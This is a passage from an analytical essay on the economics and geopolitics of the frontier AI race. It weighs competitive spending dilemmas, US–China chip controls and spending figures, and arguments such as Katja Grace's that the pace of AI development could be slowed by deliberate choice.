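| | B spends 100 | B spends 200 |
|---|---|---|
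| **A spends 100** | 200, 200 | 20, 280 |
| **A spends 200** | 280, 20 | 100, 100 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by spending 200 than by spending 100. If B spends 100, A earns 280 instead of 200, and if B spends 200, A earns 100 instead of 20. Spending 200 is therefore A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both spend 200 and earn 100 each, although each would have earned 200 if both had spent 100. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

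The result depends on the share of the market, s, that goes to the bigger spender. Spending an extra 100 moves a firm from level to ahead, or from behind to level. Either way, the firm gains s − ½ of the market, so the extra spending pays only if 600 × (s − ½) is more than 100, or s is above two thirds. If s were 60%, both firms would spend 100 without any agreement, because outspending a rival would cut a firm's earnings from 200 to 160, and matching a bigger spender would cut them from 140 to 100.

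The trap also weakens if the firms can keep raising their bids. Suppose that s is 80% and that each firm can also spend 300. If both are spending 200, either would gain by going up to 300, since it would earn 180 instead of 100. But if both reach 300, they earn nothing, and either would do better to drop back to 100, accept a fifth of the market and earn 20. A race like this can end because one firm decides that second place is more profitable. (All of this leaves out the chance that racing ends in disaster for everyone, which makes for a different game.)

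### Is the AI market that lopsided?

A winner-take-most market is one in which a small lead brings a much larger share of the profit. There are good reasons to doubt that AI is such a market. In Korinek and Vipra's 2024 ranking, users only slightly preferred the top model to Google's. A small lead in quality could still win a large share of sales, because a customer who slightly prefers one model may use it for everything. But Goldstein and Salib point out that followers can catch up cheaply, so that share might not last. Pichai said, on the same call as his remark about underinvesting, that models were roughly "converging" on similar basic abilities.

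The cloud companies' results also look more like those of a growing market than a fight over a fixed one. *The $665 billion question* (Brady, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud business grew 40% in the first quarter of 2026, while Alphabet's had its fastest growth since 2020 and Amazon's saw solid demand. Growth changes the payoffs from spending. If the market grows from 600 to 800 when both firms spend 200, each earns 200, the same as it would have earned by holding back. If the market grows by more, both firms are better off for having spent more, so neither is trapped.

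Pichai's point about surplus data centres also favours the view that competition forces companies to spend. If a firm can recover half of its extra 100 by reusing or reselling what it built, the extra spending pays once s is above 58%. Brady notes that a strong cloud business can resell spare capacity, and she suggests that this may be one reason Meta's shares fell in April while Amazon's rose. However, AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, and if every company overbuilds, they will all be trying to sell spare capacity at the same time.

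The size of the prize probably matters more. If the market were worth 6,000 and the costs stayed the same, spending more would pay off whenever s was above 52%. So an executive who expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars can justify spending more without believing that the winner takes nearly everything. If the prize were $4 trillion, Meta would recover an extra $200 billion of spending by raising its share five percentage points.

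But a prize that large also makes the race much less of a trap. With 6,000 at stake, each firm earns 2,800 if both race and 2,900 if both hold back, a difference of about 3%. Executives who expect an enormous prize have a strong reason to race and little financial reason to want everyone to stop. Their best reason to want a slower race would be fear that the technology is dangerous.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

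Anthropic's change of policy is the best recent case for the view that competition leaves no choice. In 2023, it promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures failed to keep up with them. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that a lab that stopped would find it harder to do useful safety research. Anthropic said it might still delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

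This is stronger evidence than Pichai's or Zuckerberg's remarks because Anthropic was giving up something it had publicly called important. If a company like that, with a trust to limit its investors' power, concludes that it can't stop alone, others probably won't try.

Still, the decision doesn't show how much a pause would have hurt Anthropic, because the company dropped its promise without trying one. On Mowshowitz's figures, its cash in October would have covered its latest quarterly compute bill 13 times over. That bill is growing fast, but Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it paused training, so it could probably have survived a pause of several months. It would have risked its place at the frontier, and its argument depends on that place being valuable for safety. Any lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, though not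 all of them can be right.

Many experts share the worry about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers during the process. Of 24 risks, the experts rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as equally the most severe. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so a crash in AI investment could qualify without any unsafe model.

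When the same experts were asked to assume that practical safeguards were in place, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%. So they regarded competition as dangerous but thought people could do a lot about it. A believer in Dafoe's theory would reply that competition keeps companies from adopting the safeguards that the survey assumed.

### Who raised the stakes first?

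The main objection to this view is that competition explains why companies follow a rival's spending but not why any company raised its spending first. No rival was about to put OpenAI or xAI out of business for staying small. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for compute, more than three years before ChatGPT existed, and Musk had no market position to defend when he founded xAI in 2023.

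One reply is that in the spending game, when s is above two thirds, spending 200 is the better choice even against a rival that spends only 100, so the firm that moves first needs no special motive. But that firm has to believe that the market is large or lopsided enough, and in 2019 nobody knew the size of the market for frontier AI. OpenAI's founders acted on a belief that many well-informed people did not share.

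A better reply, suggested by Dafoe's theory, is that it doesn't matter whose belief it was. If enough people are free to make a bet, someone will make it, and if it succeeds, the rest have to follow. This argument works well for 2019, when training a leading language model cost millions of dollars at most and many companies and governments could have tried. It is weaker now because a larger bet takes tens of billions of dollars, and only a handful of people can commit that much. One of them may always be willing, but with so few, that depends on who they happen to be.

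## The view that the United States must stay ahead of China

If every American chief executive with a large AI budget agreed to slow down, many people in Washington would see that as a disaster, because Chinese companies would carry on.

People who hold this view argue that AI will determine which country is strongest, militarily and economically, and that China will keep developing it whatever the United States does. They conclude that if the United States slows down, it will lose its lead to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version of the first claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in order to criticise it. The paper also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

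In one way, this argument is stronger than the commercial one. A company that holds back risks its profits but can still go to court if a rival steals from it, while a country that falls behind may have nobody to protect it. The United States also has only one serious rival. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models.

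### Two reasons to want a lead

People who accept the argument disagree about what a lead is for. The Trump administration mainly wants American companies to develop AI as fast as they can, and has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, judges success largely by market share. In his view, the United States wins if most of the world runs its AI on American chips and models.

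Others want the United States to have a lead so that it can give some of it up for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He wanted the country to race ahead and then use part of its lead for extra work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also wants to stay ahead but said this should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

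A lead would let the United States slow down only briefly. If China keeps up its own pace, a United States that is six months ahead could pause for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before China catches up. If it uses that time early, it won't have it later, when the models may be more dangerous. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted to save the lead for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

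The two camps also tend to disagree about selling chips to China. People who want a long lead usually want to sell very few. Sacks has defended some sales, arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it grow.

### What Washington has done

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, the plan supports such models, wider access to compute, and exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies. Exports could raise private spending by bringing in more customers, but the plan cannot provide any money because only Congress can do that.

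Trump also signed an order that month to speed up federal permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. This lets companies invest sooner, but it has little effect on state decisions, such as Louisiana's vote on the gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus.

The most valuable federal support is probably a tax rule that applies to every industry. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $21 billion. Under the ordinary schedule, it would get the same saving over about six years. The rule changes the total tax little, but companies get the cash sooner and can spend it on the next data centre.

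Export controls have changed direction several times. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most of the world. In January 2026, the department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

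In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip export rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, and the new rule requires a licence for data centres that provide these companies with "significant" compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

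Because American buyers are exempt, the licence requirement will probably redirect spending as well as limit it. A Malaysian company that wants to build an AI data centre now has to wait for a licence, while Microsoft or Google can proceed without one and report the shipment afterwards.

In China, the controls are moving money towards domestic chips. 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), a Chinese report on the latest earnings calls, says Tencent's managers expect every Chinese company to depend on domestic chips in the long run and think the newest restrictions will speed this up. Alibaba forecast that its cloud business would grow by 30–45% in its next financial year, while investors had expected more than 50%. But in early 2027 it also plans to start mass-producing a chip with three times the computing power of its current one.

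So the controls slow Chinese AI now but help to pay for a Chinese chip industry later. Their overall effect depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve. Alibaba says it will be able to train very large models on its own chips by early 2027. In *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay published in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Alibaba has a reason to reassure its investors, but both could be right, because training a large model doesn't require the best chips.

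### What Chinese companies spend

In a race, each side speeds up because the other does. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military competition over AI was real but did not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. For frontier models, money is the easiest thing to compare. The figures below come from a Moody's analysis reported by Caixin Global (2026), with dollar amounts for Tencent and Baidu converted at the article's rate for Alibaba.

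| Company | Capital spending, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | $44.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.9 billion |
| Meta | $31.1 billion |
| Alibaba | $10.0 billion |
| Tencent | About $7.8 billion |
| Baidu | About $1.7 billion |

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is privately held and doesn't publish its capital spending. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, which would put it in the same range as Alibaba and Tencent.

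Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion in 2026, about a fifth of the more than $785 billion it expects from six American ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* similarly estimates Chinese AI investment at $139 billion, or 15–20% of the American level. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, notes that Rhodium surveyed 13 listed companies, so its total would exclude ByteDance, which is unlisted.

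China's spending has only recently begun to catch up in proportion to America's. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, which covers a slightly different set of companies, puts the ratio of Chinese to American spending at one to six in 2020 and one to ten in 2024. The ratio was still about one to ten in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. The gap in dollars is growing even after this year's jump in Chinese spending. Moody's thinks the American companies' spending could approach $1 trillion in 2027, while the Chinese companies' spending stays at about its 2026 level.

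It's also unclear whether the jump will last. Capital spending by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent more than doubled in the second quarter, a faster rise than at the three largest American cloud businesses. Over the previous four quarters, though, Chinese cloud companies' spending grew by 30% and their American peers' by 76%, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), which reports figures from the investment bank Jefferies. In the third quarter, Alibaba's spending fell by a quarter. Tencent's rose to 63.6 billion yuan, but its managers said that figure included abnormally high advance payments.

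Both companies expect their spending to fall after 2028. They may not build less, because they expect domestic chips to be much cheaper by then. Still, Amazon and Alphabet have not said when their own spending might peak.

Chinese AI companies earn less than American ones. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium's report. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than a million yuan (under $150,000) a day. Outside investment doesn't make up the difference. Stan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States.

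DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, gets much of its money from its founder's hedge fund, which trades Chinese shares. The founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will probably hold China back more than chip controls in the long run.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most recent estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. Sullivan said about six months in October 2026, and *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally give the same figure. Wang estimated six to nine months in November. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, China's immature chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better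 model's answers).

Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap by performance rather than by time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models are only about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. This doesn't contradict the other estimates. If the best score on a test rises by 6% a year, a model that scores 3% less is six months behind.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. A lab that keeps its best model to itself is further ahead than they suggest.

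The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. Part of the difference between the two figures may come from chips that Chinese labs rent abroad or smuggle in, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count as China's.

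China lacks chips much more than it lacks buildings or electricity. According to Caixin Global, it had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2025, more than half the American total of 52 gigawatts. Wang adds that China has built nearly 2,000 gigawatts of power generation since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States has.

American labs use far more money and compute than Chinese labs but lead by only six to nine months. One explanation is that Chinese labs learn from American ones through distillation and published research, which fits Goldstein and Salib's argument that it is cheap to follow the leader. If so, extra American spending also speeds up China and may do little to lengthen the lead.

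Going by the spending figures, the United States also has some room to slow down. If the six American companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, they would still spend about four times the $193 billion that Rhodium forecasts for China. Staying ahead is therefore a poor argument for any particular American budget, unless a small change in spending would greatly affect the lead.

### What China is trying to build

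China's official plans are mainly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for more than 70% adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It has no comparable target for how capable the best Chinese model should be. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a national strategy of investing in core industries, providing reliable open-source platforms and integrating AI widely, and contrasts it with an American bet that frontier AI will soon transform productivity.

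In April 2023, China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of artificial general intelligence seriously, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* names Alibaba and DeepSeek as rare Chinese companies aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and said the final goal was superintelligence. So at least one of China's largest spenders on AI says it has the same goal as the American labs.

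### Who decides in China?

Company executives in China set the budgets, as they do in the United States, but within limits that party leaders can change at any time. The best-known example is that of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who criticised financial regulators in public in 2020. The authorities then stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, his payments company. Wang writes that the leaders of Chinese labs can't forget what happened to him. Even holding most of the votes, which can make a founder almost impossible to remove in the United States, would not protect one in China.

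The state also provides some of the money. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists the main sources as technology companies, the government budget, state-dominated banks, stock markets and state-backed funds. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. As they leave, labs without a rich parent company have more reason to turn to the state.

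Party leaders don't seem to be using this power to make companies spend as much as possible. An official party publication has warned against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). The summary of Rhodium's report says AI will make up only 1.5–2% of all investment in China by 2027. Doubling that share would bring Chinese AI spending to nearly $400 billion. The government could order state banks to lend much of the difference, but the companies would then struggle to buy enough chips.

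Beijing's chip policy is more revealing. Chinese labs are desperate for Nvidia's chips, but Wang reports that the government restricts these chips because it wants companies to buy Chinese ones. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing appears willing to accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States.

This counts against the idea that China is racing as hard as it can, but it doesn't mean that China would stop if the United States did. Alibaba and ByteDance compete with each other as well as with American companies, and meeting the "AI Plus" targets would still require better models. The second step of the argument is therefore partly right. China will very likely carry on, but at a pace limited by its shortage of chips and money.

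### Does it matter who is first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the first step of the argument. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that new technologies give the most power to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy. A common view is that the winner is instead the country that invents something first and dominates a few new industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, describes his three main cases.

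In Britain's industrial revolution, productivity rose sharply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Ding attributes the rise to factories, mechanisation and a large supply of skilled mechanics. He attributes the rise in American productivity between 1870 and 1914 to the gradual spread of electricity, interchangeable parts and other innovations through the economy.

Japan is his most useful case because it had a lead and didn't benefit as expected. In the 1980s, it excelled at semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people thought it would overtake the United States. But American companies made better use of computers, partly because the United States had more software engineers.

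If AI follows this pattern, a lead of six months hardly matters, because the technology will take decades to spread. A government that agreed with Ding would put more effort into training engineers and helping ordinary companies adopt AI. It might still want as many data centres, because running AI for a whole economy takes a lot of compute.

One reply to Ding is that no earlier technology could do research. If AI made research ten times faster, a country with a six-month lead could make five years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached the same point. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but note that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow everything down. Military uses are another difficulty for Ding, since a cyberweapon can do damage without spreading through the economy.

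Ding thinks the two countries are in a much longer contest, and China might do well in it. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone and needs to combine its demand and production with those of its allies. On that view, staying ahead depends at least as much on keeping allies as on building the next model first.

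### The case against racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They think racing raises the risk of catastrophe, and that cooperation could provide most of the same benefits with less danger. They also think winning may not bring lasting dominance. For example, spies could steal the winner's methods, and better algorithms would eventually let others build similar systems on ordinary hardware. Their argument is about whether racing is wise, so it would still apply if both countries were already racing.

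In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall developed the argument in the paper on the triple risk. The first risk is that the United States could lose, because a country that starts a race for fear of falling behind might provoke its rival into trying harder and then be overtaken.

The second danger is war. Governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. If one side seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues think there are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over its data centres. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

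The third danger is that people lose control of AI, in which case it doesn't matter which country built it. Building AGI is faster without much regard for safety, so a race rewards whoever takes less care. A race also leaves less time for alignment research and makes both sides more secretive.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there is a race to superintelligence. They see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they blame American companies and officials for most of the talk about a race. They count the H200 sales as evidence that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in one either. They fear that China will start racing because Americans keep saying it already is.

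This is the weaker part of their case. Volz and Metz report that both governments see AI as decisive for military and economic power. Wu's talk of superintelligence came from one of China's biggest spenders on AI, and a Chinese lab that can't afford the largest models may look uninterested in them. The argument about losing control depends instead on how likely AI is to escape control and whether a race makes that more likely.

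Aschenbrenner argues that a careful country has to stay ahead because a careless one would otherwise develop advanced AI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that this strategy works only if China does not attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accepts American terms or can be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The American government must also want to use its lead for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

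The best American labs are six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but each American lab has closer rivals at home. If Anthropic paused for three months, it could fall behind OpenAI and Google long before any Chinese company caught up. To use the lead over China for safety, American labs would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

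## The view that the pace of AI is a choice

Any plan to slow down together assumes that people can change the pace of AI. Two independent arguments support that assumption. The first is that frontier AI takes so much money, so many chips and so much electricity that the few people who supply them could slow it down. The second is that when powerful people call AI inevitable, they attract money and discourage regulation, which helps to make it so.

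### The few who could hold back

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, set out much of the practical case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote for people who feared that AI might kill everyone but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She found it odd that some of them had spent 15 years trying to work out how to build a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought persuading people to wait was too ambitious.

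Grace thinks people exaggerate the forces behind technology. They assume that a delay is worthless unless it's permanent, or that a law is useless if a single dangerous project escapes it. She lists valuable technologies held back by worries about safety or ethics, and guesses that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Funders could invest elsewhere, labs could publish less of the research that helps their rivals, and governments could limit the production and sale of chips, so slowing down needn't mean sabotage or a world government.

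In *On Inevitability* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti suggests calling an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years, since almost anything will happen if you wait long enough. He denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because so few people can advance the frontier. By his count there are really only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and they keep hiring each other's researchers. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Two is too low, since Google DeepMind used nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but his argument would still hold if there were five.

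The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar case in the Guardian in 2025. In the opening, republished in his newsletter, Obsolete, he quotes Sam Altman's remark that "Technology happens because it is possible" and replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices. He accepts that powerful forces influence those choices, but thinks people can change those forces too.

Put together, the practical argument runs roughly like this:

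1. Large advances in frontier AI over the next several years will take enormous amounts of compute.
2. A small number of people and governments control most of the money, chips and electricity behind that compute.
3. If they held back, nobody else could replace what they supply for several years.
4. Enough of them could hold back at the same time, by choice or because a law made them.
5. So people could delay those advances by several years.

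The first two premises are strong. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is speaking for himself, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain AI a lot of leverage. The third premise becomes less plausible the longer the delay has to last.

The fourth is the weakest. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admitted she had little evidence. The evidence since then is discouraging. In May 2023, as she reported in Time, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet Anthropic now spends over 20 times as much on compute and infrastructure in a quarter as it did in all of 2023. Signing a statement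 is easy, and perhaps none of them was as worried as Grace had in mind. But fear of AI isn't enough if each leader expects the others to carry on.

A law could solve that problem within one country. Carlsmith has more hope for this than for restraint between countries, because one of the main purposes of government is to make people coordinate when they otherwise wouldn't. But he is still fairly pessimistic about it. Borretti is more confident and says that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. That looks wrong, because a single campaign fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

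Agreeing to slow down is harder between countries, because no government has authority over them all. Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, the Chinese can too. This works only if both governments come to share his view of the danger. Grace more usefully suggests that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from regulating AI, China is in a very good position to propose that both slow down.

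### When waiting is the better move

The game about two companies' spending left out the chance that racing ends in disaster. Grace puts it in. In her version, each of two players can build advanced AI, at a cost of 1, or wait. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one player has built, the builder takes 10 from the other. On average, A and B get:

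| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −1 by building, so A should wait. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by waiting, so A should build. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does and both are better off if both wait.

The trap returns when the chance of disaster is lower. If the other numbers stay the same, building is always better when the risk is below 45%, and waiting is always better when it is above 90%. Grace reports that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, which seems to favour racing. But in her numbers, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it were ten times as bad, a player whose rival was waiting would do better to wait at any risk above about 8%.

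But people differ in how much danger they see and in what they stand to gain. Carlsmith says that someone who doesn't believe in the danger will build AI regardless of what others do. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a great deal to the companies' investors and researchers. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all walk across carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than someone else would.

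### Would cheaper AI undo the delay?

The usual reply to the third premise is that, over time, more people will be able to build any given AI system. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. In his view, if all the powerful developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

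If a model costs $10 billion to train today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, matching it will cost about $120 million in four years, which many companies and governments could afford. Rivals also copy methods quickly, which is why Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky". Once a developer has released an open-weight model, it can't take back the copies.

But costs would probably fall more slowly if the leading labs slowed down. Labs find better methods partly by running experiments, so with less compute they would find fewer. Their followers would also have less to copy. If the leading labs stopped advancing, followers could use distillation to catch up, but they would then have to fund their own research to go further.

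Grace accepts that even a huge effort might delay AI by only a couple of years. She thinks the delay could still be worthwhile, because safety researchers would get more done, relations between countries might improve, and the public could change its mind as fast as it did about Covid in February 2020. In Borretti's terms, falling costs are a good reason to think that a capability is 30-inevitable, but not that it is 5-inevitable.

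### Progress stored up for later

A slowdown could also end in a sudden jump if unused potential builds up in the meantime, which AI researchers call an overhang. If a law capped the size of training runs for two years while the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, labs could train on about 11 times as much compute almost as soon as the cap ended. Everyone would have less time to adjust to each new level of capability, and safety researchers would never have studied the models in between.

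In this example, the jump only takes AI to where it would have been without the cap. So the slowdown is harmful on balance only if the suddenness does more harm than the extra time does good. That could be true, but people who make this objection rarely estimate either.

The size of the jump also depends on what the law limits. If governments restricted chip production, there would be few spare chips when the cap ended. Even without that restriction, chip makers would probably build fewer if their best customers couldn't use more. Better methods are harder to restrict. Labs could use some of them under the cap, but others might help only in larger training runs, and those methods would accumulate until the cap ended.

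Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, used a version of this argument to defend that work. He thought avoiding the work would make people underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI company Conjecture, argues instead that using up an overhang is just another way of making AI more capable sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason in steps. For a few years only a small circle of people knew the technique. Once it became public, labs trained their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

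Grace lists several arguments of this kind for going fast now, including that safety research works best on models already close to being dangerous. She finds them plausible but knows of no analysis that settles any of them.

### Objections from people who share the fear

Some of Grace's critics were as worried about AI as she was. She quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail because voters and politicians like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought such attempts would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. Grace replies that governments restrict such research all the time, and that many AI researchers see a serious risk themselves, so asking for caution is hardly an attack on them.

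Another objection, which she takes from the writer Scott Alexander, is that public criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies. A lab with a large safety team might heed it, while a firm that says it is only building useful tools ignores it. This is a good objection to relying on companies' consciences, but a weaker one to limits on compute, which would apply to anyone with enough chips, whatever they say they are building.

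Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, commented on a copy of the essay that peterhartree (2022) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed with many of Grace's points but thought she had grouped very different things together. He took slowing AI to mean reducing the rate at which its capabilities improve, which delaying a release may not do. Another reader, Seo Sanghyeon, thought delaying releases would slow AI because fewer releases would bring in less funding. Brundage replied that progress had depended mostly on other things, such as investors who didn't need revenue soon and cheaper chips, which owed a lot to video games, but that this might change.

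Customers' payments now cover much of what the labs spend on compute, so Seo's argument is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2022.

### How a prediction can help to make itself true

The argument about language comes mostly from critics of the industry. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group, thinks talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability". James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Both are more concerned with surveillance and working conditions than with extinction, and they want the public to decide both how fast companies build AI and what kinds they build.

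Their accounts suggest a loop:

1. Executives announce that AGI is coming soon, and that if one company doesn't build it, another will.
2. Investors who believe this put money into the leading labs, because they don't want to miss out.
3. The labs buy compute and hire researchers who might otherwise have worked on different kinds of AI.
4. Governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own companies.
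5. AI improves faster than it would have done, the prediction looks better, and investors are readier to believe the next one.

This loop can continue without anyone lying. Borretti adds that the belief also affects people who fear AI, because those who are sure superintelligence is coming put all their effort into making it safe and never ask whether anyone should build it.

The loop works only if money produces progress, which it doesn't always do. AI Now recounts that in the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and that the programme failed. O'Sullivan notes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-20th century. So confident predictions can speed up a technology only if it works.

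Talk of a race can also start one more directly, by changing what each side expects the other to do. In Grace's game with a 50% risk, a player should wait if it is sure the other will wait, but build if it sees more than a 20% chance that the other will build. If a few speeches raised that estimate from 10% to 30% on both sides, both would build, and each would take the other's decision as proof that it had been right. Carlsmith makes the same point in general terms and concludes that cooperation becomes more likely when a side credibly shows it is willing to hold back.

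*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early study of the risks of talking about AI development as a race, even if no race is under way. It also covered the risks of an actual race, such as conflict and corner-cutting on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk partly reflected real changes in strategy, as labs competed for researchers and China announced its ambitions in AI.

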